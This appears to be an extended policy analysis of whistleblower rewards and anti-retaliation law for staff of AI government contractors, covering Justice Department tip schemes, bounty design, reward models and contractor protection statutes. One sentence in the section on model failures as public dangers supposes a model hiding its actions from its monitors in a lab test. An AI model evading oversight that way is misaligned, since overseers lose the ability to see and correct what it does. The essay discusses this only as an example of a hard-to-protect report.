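### The Justice Department's programmes

In August 2024 the Justice Department began a three-year trial of awards for tips about corporate crime. The tip must lead to more than $1 million in net forfeited proceeds, meaning money or property the government takes because of its connection with a crime. JD Supra, which publishes law firms' articles, reports that an award can be up to 30 percent of the first $100 million, with a lower rate on amounts between $100 million and $500 million. There is no guaranteed minimum.

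The trial originally covered foreign corruption, crimes involving financial institutions, domestic corruption and fraud on private health insurers. The department added four categories in 2025, according to Mondaq. The trial now covers procurement fraud, which could include an AI contractor lying to an agency. If the benefits contractor forfeited $6 million after a criminal case, the engineer could receive up to $1.8 million. A qui tam suit over the same loss has a lower standard of proof and, if successful, could bring the engineer $2.7 million or more.

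The trial also gives companies a reason to take internal reports seriously. A company that discloses the misconduct to the department within 120 days of receiving an internal report can qualify for a presumption that the department will not prosecute. A contractor may still have to make a separate disclosure under its contract.

The US Justice Department's antitrust division started its own whistleblower reward programme in July 2025. According to Mondaq, it paid its first award, $1 million, to a person whose information contributed to a case with a $3.28 million criminal fine. The programme would be relevant if two AI suppliers secretly agreed which of them would win a government contract.

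On 20 October 2026 the department announced another scheme, the Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program. It pays $10,000 to $30,000 for a tip that leads to criminal charges, and the whistleblower can still qualify for a larger reward later, according to the Justice Department (2026). Payment generally comes soon after the charges become public, and the government does not have to win the case or collect any money first. The scheme runs alongside the 2024 pilot program.

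The Treasury has committed $25 million, but EconoTimes' *Trump's Fraud-Tip Reward Claims Clash With Justice Department Rules* (2026) reports that the department did not specify how much of this was for awards. The full amount would pay for between 833 and 2,500 tips. At the launch, President Trump instead described an uncapped payment of 1 percent of the money recovered, with no prosecution required. The written rules contain no such payment and leave every award to the department's discretion.

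Whether AI contractors fall within the scheme depends on which agency they supply. The Justice Department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) page lists federal health care offences and fraud on "programs or benefits" run by eight bodies:

- the Departments of Agriculture, Labor, Health and Human Services, Housing and Urban Development, Education, and Veterans Affairs
- the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense
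- the Small Business Administration

The page does not mention AI or procurement. A contractor that lied about a screener for veterans' benefits could reasonably count as defrauding a listed programme. The case is less certain for a company that lied about a targeting tool for the Army, because the page's examples, such as food aid, unemployment benefits and student aid, suggest that the department had false benefit claims in mind. The list omits the Social Security Administration, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration, all of which could buy AI systems. Even a tip that qualifies may get little attention, because the department is prioritising hospices, home health care, day care and special services.

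The new scheme would suit an engineer who needs money quickly and has clear proof of a crime. But $30,000 would not replace many months of an engineer's salary. Sending a tip also doesn't stop another employee from filing a qui tam suit first and becoming the relator. Baker accepts that long waits are a problem for whistleblowers but argues that the scheme largely duplicates existing ones.

The table compares the programmes using the benefits case.

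| Programme | What the tip must lead to | Payment | Would it cover the benefits contractor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Sanctions above $1 million | 10–30 percent of money collected | Only if it misled investors |
| CFTC | Sanctions above $1 million | 10–30 percent of money collected | Only if the case involved commodities or derivatives |
| NHTSA | Sanctions above $1 million | 10–30 percent of money collected | No, vehicles only |
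| Justice Department, corporate crime | Forfeiture above $1 million | Up to 30 percent, less above $100 million | Yes, if it committed procurement fraud |
| Justice Department, fraud tips | Criminal charges | $10,000–30,000 | Probably, if a listed agency runs the benefit |

### Designing a programme for AI contracts

An award programme needs an agency that can impose penalties. The agency that bought a faulty AI system can withhold payment or end the contract, but neither produces a penalty from which to pay an award. The Administrative False Claims Act lets agencies pursue false claims of up to $1 million each through their own hearings, with the Justice Department's approval. The benefits agency could perhaps use it against individual $833,000 invoices. However, the Act covers false claims and statements, not dangerous systems, and it doesn't reward tipsters.

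The agency that bought the AI may also be a poor enforcer. NHTSA has no stake in the cars it investigates, but a benefits agency may not want to prove that its own screener was faulty. This conflict of interest matters more in an agency award program than in a qui tam case, because nobody else can pursue the tip. Congress could give the power to enforce to an office outside the agencies that buy AI, though that office would need its own technical staff.

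Congress would also have to decide what conduct to penalise. Following the example of the vehicle programme, it could penalise failure to report a serious incident on time. Missing the 72-hour deadline in the illustrative notice clause is only a breach of contract, but a law could make it punishable by a fine. The engineer could then use the same dated records that would prove the breach to qualify for an award.

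A $1 million penalty threshold would exclude many AI contracts. It is 5 percent of the $20 million benefits contract but 20 percent of a $5 million contract for a targeting tool. For a firm with a $400,000 subcontract to clean training data, the penalty would have to exceed two and a half times the value of the subcontract. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so the fine for a single violation could not exceed the threshold in the federal programmes.

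A threshold of $100,000 would still save the agency from processing claims over trivial sums. The minimum award, at 10 percent, would then be $10,000, the same as the lowest payment in the Justice Department's new scheme. The agency could also add together penalties from several contracts, since a supplier may sell the same faulty model to several agencies. Adopting the SEC's presumption in favour of 30 percent would keep small cases simple, because staff would not have to argue over the exact share.

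Congress should set a deadline for the rules and, as it did for vehicles, let the agency pay awards before the rules are ready. Early awards alone are not enough, because an engineer deciding whether to risk a career needs to know in advance whether repair work counts towards the award and whether former employees qualify. NHTSA took nine years to answer such questions in its rules, and an AI system might go through dozens of versions in that time.

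The rules should also state whether compliance staff can receive awards. The SEC generally excludes people who work mainly in compliance or internal audit, so that they do not profit from problems the company pays them to find. They can still qualify if they reasonably believe a report is needed to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or investors, if the company is obstructing an investigation, or if 120 days have passed since they reported internally. An AI contractor may employ safety testers, model auditors and "responsible AI" officers whose jobs resemble compliance. Excluding them all would deny awards to many of the people most likely to find a fault.

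A 120-day wait is also too long when a system is still making decisions about people. In that time the benefits contractor would send about four more invoices, worth $3.3 million, and the screener would get roughly 3,600 more claims wrong. A better rule might require testers to report internally first but let them go to the government after perhaps 14 days, or immediately if people are being seriously harmed. The SEC's exception for financial injury would also need to cover injury to the public.

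Programmes differ most over people who took part in the wrongdoing. The Justice Department's new scheme excludes anyone who actively participated in the fraud. The SEC can pay them a reduced award unless they have been convicted of a related crime. The vehicle law excludes those who deliberately caused a violation without direction from their employer, so an employee who followed orders may still qualify. This seems the best model for AI contracts, because a junior engineer told to report a figure as 3 percent instead of 9 may be the only witness willing to talk, and the manager who gave the order should not profit from reporting it.

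Some participants will worry more about prison than money. In April 2024 the Justice Department began a separate pilot programme that offers non-prosecution agreements to people involved in certain crimes, including government contract fraud. According to JD Supra, they must disclose everything they know, help investigators, give up what they gained and compensate the victims. An AI programme could refer participants to this pilot when they first make contact, before they hand over evidence against themselves.

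## Paying for reports that recover no money

A reward based on a share of penalties pays nothing when the contractor has behaved honestly, because there is no penalty to share. An engineer who traces a near miss, such as the tenfold dose that a nurse caught in the hospital example, would receive nothing. Neither would someone who finds a weakness before an agency starts using a system, or who reports that a benefits screener has become less accurate through nobody's fault. These can be the most useful reports an agency receives, because there is still time to prevent the harm. To pay for them, the government needs another way to set the amount and another source of money.

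### Bug bounties and fixed payments

Software companies have long used bug bounties to pay outsiders for finding flaws in their products. An organisation running a bounty announces which systems people may test and how much it will pay for flaws of each severity. A finder sends in the steps needed to reproduce a flaw. If the organisation's staff can reproduce it, they pay the finder and fix the problem, without anyone having to prove that a law was broken.

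The Pentagon's first bounty, Hack the Pentagon, paid about $75,000 in 2016 for 138 valid reports of flaws in public websites, or roughly $540 each. In 2022 a week-long bounty, Hack U.S., offered $500 for a high-severity flaw and $1,000 for a critical one. Both programmes had fixed dates and a fixed scope, but the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office later opened a bounty that ran for a year. A continuous offer suits AI systems better, because a fault may appear only after a model update.

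In January 2024 the same office announced two bounties for finding bias in AI systems (Nextgov, *Pentagon's new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems*, 2024). The first began with open-source chatbots and required no coding experience. MilitarySpot reported that two companies, ConductorAI and Bugcrowd, would score the entries and the department would fund the payments. In a later exercise on military medicine, the office and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence examined three language models and found hundreds of possible vulnerabilities (DefenseScoop, 2025).

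It is harder to set a reward for reporting a possible bias than for reporting a website flaw. A tester can show that a website let an intruder in, but one piece of bad medical advice might be due to chance. To show a pattern, the tester may have to ask the model the same question hundreds of times, changing only the patient's race or sex.

Public bounties are also of limited use for systems like the benefits screener, which an agency cannot open to outsiders without exposing claimants' files. The people who already have access to those files work for the agency or the contractor, and bounties commonly exclude staff who built the system. A scheme for AI contracts could keep the price list and the reproducibility test but let the contractor's staff take part. The amounts below are illustrative.

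| What could have happened if nobody had reported the fault | Payment |
|---|---|
| Minor harm to a few people, or a brief interruption of service | $1,000 |
| Serious harm to one person, or wrongful loss of benefits for ten or more | $10,000 |
| Deaths, or wrongful loss of benefits for hundreds | $50,000 |

The engineer in the hospital case would receive $50,000. If the scheme accepted 500 reports a year, 400 in the lowest band, 80 in the middle and 20 in the highest, it would pay out $2.2 million a year.

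### Federal employee awards and prizes

A federal agency's inspector general can already pay a cash award to an agency employee whose disclosure of fraud, waste or mismanagement saves the agency money. The award cannot exceed $10,000 or 1 percent of the savings, whichever is less. If a caseworker's disclosure saved the benefits agency $6 million, the caseworker could receive only $10,000, because 1 percent of the savings would be $60,000. A disclosure that led the agency to restore wrongly denied benefits would increase its spending, so it might not qualify.

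A separate law lets agencies reward employees for a special act in the public interest, without having to show that it saved money. These awards can reach $10,000, or $25,000 with approval from the government's personnel office. An agency could reward a caseworker who catches a dangerous near miss, but not the contractor's engineer, who is not a federal employee.

Prizes are open to people outside government and can be much larger. Agencies have a general power to run prize competitions, though the agency head must approve any that pays more than $1 million in cash. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, awarded $4 million to the winner of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build AI systems that find and repair software flaws. But agencies usually offer prizes for solving problems they have already described, and an incident report is most valuable when it reveals a problem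 the agency didn't know it had.

The House Armed Services Committee's May draft of the defence bill includes two prize programmes, one for biotechnology research and one for solving operational problems. The draft's AI incident programme would protect contractor staff who report in good faith, but it offers them no money. Congress could authorise fixed payments for these reports without changing the rest of the programme.

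### South Korea's public-interest rewards

South Korea's national scheme pays for some reports even when the government recovers nothing. Whistleblowers whose reports bring in public revenue can claim up to 30 percent of it. A separate reward is available for reports that prevent a loss to a public institution or otherwise serve the public interest (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Anti-Corruption 2026*). In December 2023 the government raised the maximum for this second reward from 200 million to 500 million won, or roughly $360,000 at about 1,400 won to the dollar (Asia Business Daily, *Public Interest Whistleblower Rewards Increased to Up to 500 Million KRW*).

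Actual payments are usually far below the maximum. The rewards for 2023 totalled 404 million won, or about $290,000, according to Asia Business Daily's *The Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission Awards 404 Million Won*. A person who reported a company for dumping untreated wastewater in a river received 5 million won, about $3,600. Asia Business Daily also reported that someone received 18 million won, under the revenue-sharing part of the scheme, for reporting a company that put less red ginseng in its drinks than it advertised.

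The Korean scheme would only partly solve the problem for AI. It covers acts that harm the public interest and breach one of several hundred listed laws. A report of illegal testing could qualify before anyone was hurt, but a report of a failure that broke no law would not.

The scheme also offers relief money for costs that result from a report, such as medical treatment, moving house and legal proceedings. For a reporter who has lost a job, this may matter more than a modest reward. The government also has a clearer basis for setting the amount, since the reporter can produce bills.

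### Where the money could come from

The simplest source of money for these rewards is an appropriation, which Congress sets aside in the budget. The $2.2 million schedule above would use less than a tenth of the $25 million that the Treasury committed to the Justice Department's fraud-tip scheme. An appropriation lets the scheme pay rewards from its first day, and the office running it has no reason to seek large fines. But Congress can cut the budget in any year, and a fixed budget gives the office a reason to reject good reports when money runs short. A central fund would avoid taking the money from the agency that bought the system, which would already be embarrassed by every accepted report.

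A second source is a fund built from past penalties, like the SEC's. Fines for fraud could pay for reports of honest failures. A $1.5 million fine, the amount Cruise paid, would cover 30 payments of $50,000. However, the fund would start empty, and the office would have an incentive to impose more fines to refill it. Congress would also have to pass a law to create it, because US agencies must generally pass the money they collect to the Treasury. South Korea's financial regulator is considering a reward fund financed by fines, which would also need a separate legal basis, according to Asia Business Daily.

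The agency could instead withhold part of the contractor's fee. If the benefits agency held back 2 percent of each $833,000 invoice, it would have $400,000 by the end of the contract. It could pay reporters from this money and return the rest to the contractor. The contractor would then have a financial reason both to prevent faults and to stop its staff from reporting them. A $50,000 payment to a reporter would reduce the refund by the same amount, and managers might try to find out who had made the report.

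A small levy that the agency never refunds would remove that temptation. At 0.25 percent, the contractor on the benefits contract would pay $50,000 into a fund shared by many contracts, however many reports its engineers sent in. Contractors would probably add the levy to their prices, so taxpayers would bear much of the cost. The levy would also do less to discourage faults, so the agency would have to penalise them through the contract's performance terms.

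### When a self-interested insider would report

Whether a reward is large enough depends on what the insider stands to lose. The following inequality is an illustration. A purely self-interested insider reports when:

p × R > q × L

Here p is the chance of payment, R is the reward, q is the chance of retaliation and L is the insider's loss from retaliation.

Suppose retaliation would cost an engineer $2 million, equal to ten years' pay at $200,000 a year. If the chance of retaliation is 0.6, the expected loss is $1.2 million. If the chance of payment is 0.1, the reward must exceed $12 million for the engineer to expect a gain. Halving the chance of retaliation to 0.3 or doubling the chance of payment to 0.2 would halve the required reward to $6 million. Protecting reporters better or hiring more investigators may therefore work as well as doubling the reward.

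If the benefits engineer could win $4.5 million in a False Claims Act case, reporting would be worthwhile only if the chance of payment were above about 27 percent. A fixed payment of $50,000 would be far too small to cover the risk. Even if that payment were certain, reporting would be worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation were below 2.5 percent. Fixed payments therefore can't replace large rewards for exposing fraud, but they suit reports that carry little personal risk, either because the employer never learns who made them or because nobody has anything to hide.

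The most important factor missing from the inequality is moral motives, which most known whistleblowers seem to have had. These motives can greatly reduce the reward needed. Suppose restoring the claimants' benefits matters as much to the engineer as receiving $1 million. The reward then has to cover only the remaining $200,000 of expected loss, so the threshold falls from $12 million to $2 million. Someone with strong enough motives would report without a reward, though a small payment might still help with a lawyer's bill.

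The calculation omits other factors that raise the threshold for reporting. Most people would prefer a certain $1.2 million to a one-in-ten chance of $12 million, and a reward that arrives in five years is worth less than the same reward paid today. The insider also has to guess the chances of being paid and of being identified. These may rise together, because the evidence most likely to earn a payment may be a file that only three people could open, which would narrow the search for its source.

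### Givati's model of the optimal reward

In *Of Snitches and Riches*, Givati (2018) looks for the smallest reward that will deter a company from breaking the law. The company compares its gain from cheating, g, with the sanction, s. A false report might lead to punishment even if the company is honest, so deterrence depends on how much cheating increases the chance of a sanction. Cheating is not profitable if it increases that chance by at least g/s.

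If the benefits contractor would gain $6 million from a false certificate and pay $18 million if caught, the ratio of gain to sanction (g/s) is one third. To deter the contractor, cheating must therefore raise its chance of a sanction by at least a third, or about 33 percentage points.

Givati then works out where those chances come from. Let a be the chance that a true report leads to a sanction and b the chance that a false one does. The likelihood that an employee reports is w, which rises with the expected reward and falls with the personal cost of reporting, C. The smallest reward that deters cheating, R, satisfies:

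a × w(aR, C) − b × w(bR, C) = g/s

The first term is the chance of a sanction if the company cheats, and the second is the chance if it is honest. Suppose true reports succeed 60 percent of the time and false ones 5 percent, and an honest contractor has a 10 percent chance of facing a false report. To deter the company from submitting the false certificate, the reward must be high enough that an employee who knows the certificate is false reports it about 56 percent of the time.

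The required reward rises with how much the whistleblower stands to lose, so a young employee at a start-up may need more than someone about to retire. It falls as true reports become more likely to succeed. If false reports become more likely to succeed, the reward has to be higher, because honesty then protects the company less and the government needs more true reports to make cheating unattractive.

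The model also implies that minor violations may need larger rewards than serious ones, if the law punishes them lightly compared with the gain. In Givati's example from tax law, a person who underpays by $100 through fraud must repay it with a 75 percent penalty, so the ratio of gain to sanction (g/s) is 0.57. The penalty for carelessness is only 20 percent, so g/s is 0.83 and deterrence requires more reporting.

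Whistleblower rewards cannot deter an AI contractor from hiding an incident if the fine is smaller than the gain from hiding it. If hiding an incident is worth $2 million to a contractor and the fine is $1 million, g/s is 2, and the contractor would be $1 million better off even if it were certain to be caught. Congress would have to raise the fine before a reward could deter the contractor.

In *A theory of whistleblower rewards* (2016), Givati finds that the optimal reward first rises with the personal harm of reporting and the risk of false reports, then drops to zero when either becomes too high. Larger rewards attract more false reports, and Givati counts the punishment of innocent companies as the main social harm of rewards. When the optimal reward is zero, the government may do better to hire investigators.

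This model is a good guide to rewarding reports of concealment but a poor one for honest near misses, where there is no cheating to deter and the government is only buying information. The main cost is checking reports, since a false report need not lead to a penalty against anyone. If each check costs $5,000 and one report in ten is valid, the agency spends $50,000 on checks for every valid report. A $10,000 payment brings the total to $60,000, which is worthwhile if the report prevents more than $60,000 in harm.

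### Collusion and manufactured incidents

A reward must also be smaller than the sanction, as Beri and Baker explain. Suppose a company faces a $100,000 fine and an employee would receive $150,000 for reporting it. The two could agree to break the law, pay the fine, collect the reward and divide the $50,000 profit. If the reward were 30 percent of the fine, they would lose $70,000 between them.

Fixed payments for honest failures cannot follow this rule, because the sanction is zero and any payment exceeds it. An engineer could loosen a setting in the screener, have a friend among the caseworkers catch the resulting errors, and split the payment. The programme should refuse to pay anyone who deliberately caused an incident and treat the claim as fraud. It should also keep logs of who changed each setting, because a contractor that shares the money may have no reason to expose the scheme.

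Honest mistakes need different treatment, because engineers who could earn $10,000 by reporting their own errors would have less reason to avoid making them. The programme could protect these engineers from punishment when they come forward, but pay only colleagues who find the errors independently.

Staff may also delay a report to let the problem grow. Givati notes that critics raise this objection to percentage rewards, and that tax and securities regulators respond by reducing awards for late reports. With fixed payments, the danger depends on how the programme measures severity. If it paid $10,000 for a fault but $50,000 once people had died, an engineer could gain $40,000 by waiting. Basing the payment on the harm the fault could have caused removes that gain. The payment could also fall by 10 percent for each week the reporter waited after discovering the fault, with an exception for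 time spent trying to get the company to fix it.

Staff could also split one problem into many claims. At $1,000 for each wrong decision, the screener's 900 errors a month would cost the programme $900,000 a month. The programme should treat events with a common cause as one incident, as the illustrative notice clause does, and divide one payment among those who helped to find the cause. Reporters may not know the cause when they write in, so the office should count the incidents after its engineers have examined the events.

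Large payments could also weaken internal reporting. *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) describes an economic model that predicts most employees will stop reporting internally once the outside reward is large enough. The programme can reduce this risk by paying the same amount to someone who told the company first, if the company passes the report on or the employee does so within a set time.

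Employers may respond to rewards as well. *Whistle‐blowing and the incentive to hire* (De Mot, 2024) models a company that may turn away a productive worker for fear that the worker will later report it. An AI contractor could similarly reduce its risk of being reported by limiting the number of engineers who can read the logs, which would make faults harder to find. The contract could require that a minimum number of people have access to the logs, including at least one tester from outside the team that built the system.

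Fabricated reports are probably the easiest abuse to control, because the office can ask for the inputs, settings and model version and try to reproduce the fault. It should still penalise people who fabricate evidence. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, a model by the economists Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, finds that larger rewards require both tougher sanctions for fraudulent reports and courts that can tell true allegations from false ones. Those sanctions should apply only to deliberate lies, because engineers who risked a penalty whenever the office failed to reproduce a fault would have good reason not to report rare and intermittent faults.

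## Protection against retaliation

Legal protection can make retaliation less likely and compensate for some of the loss when it happens. In the example above, an engineer with a 0.6 chance of losing $2 million needed a reward of more than $12 million to expect a gain. If the law gave the engineer a 0.5 chance of recovering the $2 million, the necessary reward would fall to $6 million. Compensation may take years, however, and is available only to people who reported a type of problem the law covers to a recipient it recognizes.

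### The two statutes for contractor employees

Two federal statutes protect the staff of government contractors. 10 U.S.C. 4701 applies to contracts with the Defense Department and NASA, and 41 U.S.C. 4712 applies to most others. Their terms are nearly identical. Both cover employees of prime contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients, as well as people who work for an agency under a personal services contract. An engineer working on an Army targeting tool would rely on section 4701, while one working on a civilian agency's benefits system would rely on section 4712.

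An engineer at the company that supplies the underlying model is in a weaker position. If the benefits contractor buys access to the model on ordinary commercial terms, the supplier may not be a subcontractor, and its staff would then have no claim under either statute through that contract.

The employee must reasonably believe that the information is evidence of one of the following:

- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety
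- a breach of a law, rule or regulation that is connected with a federal contract or grant
- gross mismanagement of such a contract or grant
- gross waste of federal money
- misuse of official authority over a contract or grant

An engineer who turns out to be wrong can still qualify for protection if they had good grounds for their belief. Finding 90 errors in a sample of 1,000 decisions is good grounds for a belief about the error rate, but a hunch after seeing three odd refusals probably isn't.

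Protection depends as much on who receives a report as on what it says. The Pentagon's purchasing rules, *Subpart 203.9*, list the eligible recipients as members of Congress and representatives of its committees, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office (which audits agencies for Congress), officials responsible for overseeing or managing the contract, law enforcement officials, and courts and grand juries. The list also includes managers and other employees of the contractor whose job is to investigate, discover or address misconduct.

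This list leaves out many people to whom an employee would naturally report a problem. A caseworker who uses the screener every day does not qualify, because caseworkers do not manage the contract. An engineer with a surprising test result would normally go first to the head of the contractor's machine learning team, who may not be responsible for handling misconduct. An agency's AI oversight office, one of the two recipients in the illustrative notice clause, qualifies only if it also helps oversee the contract. The benefits engineer would be safer also sending the email to the compliance office and the contracting officer.

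### From inspector general to court

An employee who suffers retaliation must first complain to the inspector general of the agency that awarded the contract. The table lists the steps, which are the same under both statutes.

| Step | Who takes it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint of retaliation | Employee | Three years from the retaliation |
| Investigation and report | Inspector general | 180 days, plus up to 180 more if the employee agrees |
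| Order granting or denying relief | Head of the agency | 30 days after receiving the report |
| Lawsuit in a federal district court | Employee | Possible after a denial, or if no order has come 210 days after the complaint (later if the employee agreed to an extension); the employee then has two years to sue |
| Appeal against an order | Employer | 60 days from the order |

The burden of proof favours the employee. Both statutes borrow the test that applies to federal employees, under which the whistleblower must show that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's decision. The employer's knowledge of the report and the timing of the decision can be enough to show this. For example, if the manager who read the benefits engineer's report of the 9 percent rate dismisses the engineer three weeks later, a court can infer the connection. The contractor must then prove by clear and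 convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway. A list of planned redundancies from the month before the report would help the contractor, unlike a poor performance review written the day after the report.

The head of the agency can order the contractor to stop the retaliation, reinstate the employee with back pay and other compensation, and pay the employee's legal costs. An appeal does not suspend the order unless the court agrees. If the contractor ignores the order, the agency must ask the Justice Department to enforce it in court, where a judge can add exemplary damages (extra money intended to punish).

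This procedure does not reinstate the engineer during the investigation. Someone earning $200,000 a year would lose about $115,000 in pay over 210 days. With the full extension, the wait could reach 390 days and the lost pay about $214,000. Back pay may eventually replace this money, but the engineer has to cover living expenses without it until then.

The agency that bought the faulty system also decides whether the engineer deserves relief. An agency head who has publicly praised the screener may be biased against the person who reported its faults. The right to go to court partly remedies this, because a judge or jury considers the case afresh. But under the Pentagon's rules, the inspector general's findings and the agency's denial are admissible as evidence, so the jury may learn that the agency has already rejected the claim.

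An engineer who tries to expose or stop false billing has a separate remedy under the False Claims Act, which provides double back pay and lets the employee go directly to federal court within three years. It would help an engineer dismissed for objecting to a false test certificate, but not one dismissed for reporting that an honestly tested system had become less accurate.

### Model failures as dangers to the public

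The danger category is the most useful one for AI incidents because it doesn't require anyone to have broken a rule. Courts have interpreted the phrase "substantial and specific danger" mainly in cases about federal employees, whose own statute uses the same words. *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008) concerned a police chief who had spoken publicly about understaffing. The federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be.

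The hospital system that recommended ten times the safe dose would probably meet this test. The fault could affect hundreds of patients and might kill one at any time, and the engineer can identify the drug, the error and the software version. The danger is specific even if the nurse caught the only known case.

Other failures are harder to classify. If the benefits screener wrongly denies someone insulin or home oxygen, it can quickly endanger their health. If it wrongly denies a cash payment, the engineer would have to argue that people who lose rent money may lose their homes and become ill. That argument is reasonable, but a court could find the danger too indirect. The engineer could strengthen the report by finding a few claimants who had already suffered serious harm.

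Warnings about advanced models may be less well protected. If a model hid its actions from its monitors in a laboratory test, an engineer might believe that later versions could cause a disaster, but would struggle to say when or how it would happen or whom it would harm. The engineer's case for protection would be much stronger if the contractor were about to connect the model to a hospital's drug pumps.

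The danger category is also oddly broad. The other four categories concern federal money, contracts or grants, but the text on danger mentions none of these. Read literally, it could protect an employee of any company with a federal contract who reported a serious danger in an unrelated consumer product. A court might require some connection with the government's business, so relying on the literal reading would be risky for an employee.

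When a failure breaks no rule and threatens nobody's health, the engineer has to use the remaining categories. Gross waste might apply if the agency pays $20 million for a screener less accurate than the caseworkers it replaced. Gross mismanagement might apply if managers saw the 9 percent rate and did nothing for months. Both require the problem to be "gross", so a modest loss of accuracy that managers are already trying to fix would probably meet neither. A breach of contract may not qualify either, because a private promise about error rates is not obviously a "law, rule or regulation".

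The earliest and most useful reports are among the least protected. An engineer fired for reporting a small, unexplained decline in an AI system's performance may have no legal claim, while a colleague who reports it only after people have been hurt may have a strong one. The proposed Pentagon incident programme would reduce this problem for defence contracts by protecting staff who report covered incidents in good faith. Congress could do the same for civilian contracts by adding AI incidents and near misses to the list of protected disclosures in 41 U.S.C. 4712.

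### Walter Tamosaitis at Hanford

The case of Walter Tamosaitis shows how slowly redress can come, even to a subcontractor's engineer with a strong safety complaint. After a career of more than 40 years, Tamosaitis was managing research and technology for URS, a subcontractor on a plant at Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington state. Bechtel was building the plant for the Energy Department to turn radioactive waste from underground tanks into glass.

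Tamosaitis was concerned about the tanks that would mix the waste inside the plant. If the mixers were too weak, solids could settle at the bottom. Hydrogen could then build up and explode, or enough plutonium could collect to start a nuclear chain reaction. Workers would not be able to enter some of the most radioactive areas once the plant was running, so the design had to be right before it started.

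Bechtel had until the end of June 2010 to resolve the mixing problem, and a fee of several million dollars depended on it. Around then, Tamosaitis gave managers a list of about 50 unresolved technical concerns. A Bechtel manager asked URS to take Tamosaitis off the project, and URS did so on 2 July. It moved him to a basement office away from the site and gave him little work.

Later that month he wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that advises the Energy Department on safety. The board investigated and reported in June 2011 that managers from the department and its contractors had discouraged staff from raising safety concerns. In 2012 the department halted work on parts of the plant to deal with technical problems, including mixing. By then Tamosaitis had drawn attention to the tanks but had not got his job back.

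Tamosaitis's own case moved much more slowly. In July 2010 he complained to the Labor Department under the Energy Reorganization Act, which protects people who report nuclear safety problems. That law lets an employee go to federal court if the department has not issued a final decision within a year. He did so in November 2011, and a judge ruled against him in 2012. URS laid him off in October 2013.

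In *Tamosaitis v. URS* (2014), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived Tamosaitis's claim against the URS subsidiary that employed him and held that he had a right to a jury. The court found enough evidence for a jury to decide whether URS had retaliated, even though his salary had not changed after the transfer. It upheld the dismissal of his claim against the Energy Department because, after adding the department to his complaint, he had not waited the required year before suing it. A state court had dismissed his suit against Bechtel.

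In August 2015, just over five years after URS removed him from the project, he settled for $4.1 million. URS did not admit wrongdoing. The settlement may well have covered his lost earnings, but a mid-career engineer who needed to find another job during those five years could not have known that any payment was coming.

The civilian contractor statute did not exist in 2010. Congress introduced it as a trial in 2013 and made it permanent in 2016. Under its timetable, Tamosaitis could have sued after 210 days instead of a year. His reports to managers responsible for dealing with misconduct would probably have qualified for protection, but his letter to the safety board might not have, because the statute's list of recipients does not include independent technical bodies. The AI equivalent would be a report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that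 tests advanced models. Its staff may understand the fault far better than an inspector general would, so Congress should add such bodies to the list.

The fee deadline also has a close parallel in AI contracts. If an agency pays a bonus when a system passes its acceptance test by a deadline, an engineer who reports 50 problems that week threatens the bonus. The agency can reduce the pressure by letting the contractor keep part of the fee if it discloses a serious fault before the test, even if it then misses the deadline.

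### The bill to strengthen contractor protection

S. 4631, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, would amend both contractor statutes. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 21 May 2026, and the Congressional Record (2026) for that day contains the full text.

The bill's most important change for engineers is that it would protect them for refusing an unlawful order, even if they have disclosed nothing. The current statutes protect disclosures. If a manager tells the benefits engineer to write 3 percent on a certificate instead of 9, and the engineer refuses and loses the job that afternoon, there may have been no disclosure for those statutes to protect.

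The bill protects refusals more narrowly than disclosures. It protects a disclosure if the employee reasonably believes it is evidence of wrongdoing, but it protects a refusal only if the order "would require" a violation of a law, rule or regulation related to a contract or grant. The refusal clause makes no allowance for a reasonable mistake. An engineer who refuses to install a model update because it seems unsafe would lose protection if the update turned out to be lawful. That engineer would do better to report the danger to a listed recipient before refusing.

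The bill also widens the group of people who can complain. It would cover former employees, but only if they made their report before leaving. An engineer who told the inspector general a month after resigning would have no claim under this wording if the old employer then warned other firms not to hire them. Contractors and subcontractors themselves would count as "protected individuals". A small firm with a $400,000 subcontract to clean training data could seek relief if the prime contractor punished it for reporting a false certificate.

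The two chambers disagree mainly about intelligence work. The current defence rules do not protect disclosures that relate to an intelligence agency or to something an employee discovered while working for one. An engineer who found a serious fault in an image recognition system for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency would therefore have to rely on the separate laws for intelligence contractors. The Senate bill would remove these exclusions, but the version the House passed on 20 July, H.R. 5578, left them in place (Congressional Record, 2026).

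Arbitration is a private hearing that employers often require staff to accept in advance. The statutes already forbid employers from making staff waive their "rights and remedies", but in *Robertson v. Intratek Computer* (2020) the Fifth Circuit held that this ban did not prevent a contractor from sending a whistleblower's claim to arbitration. Both versions of the bill would add the word "forum" and expressly cover arbitration agreements signed before a dispute. The engineer could then insist on a public jury trial, and other agencies that bought the same system may also learn of the problem from it.

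The bill also addresses retaliation requested by government officials. Under current rules, a contractor cannot excuse retaliation by showing that an official requested it, unless the request was a mandatory order that the official had authority to give. The bill would end this exception by placing all requests for retaliation outside an official's authority. The U.S. House of Representatives fact sheet notes that agency heads can already consider disciplining their own staff in these cases. The bill would add an explicit power to propose discipline for any executive branch official who requested the retaliation.

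This would not cover what happened at Hanford, where the prime contractor made the request. A subcontractor that carries out such a request is still responsible for its own retaliation, but the statutes do not clearly give its employees a claim against the company that requested it. Congress could close this gap by making contractors liable for any retaliation they request, even against another company's employees.

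Supporters argue that the government loses information when protection is weak. During the July debate, Representative Eric Burlison said the housing department's inspector general had found that a lack of protection discouraged contractors from coming forward. More than 200 organisations support the bill, according to FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*. That headline was premature, because the two chambers had approved different texts.

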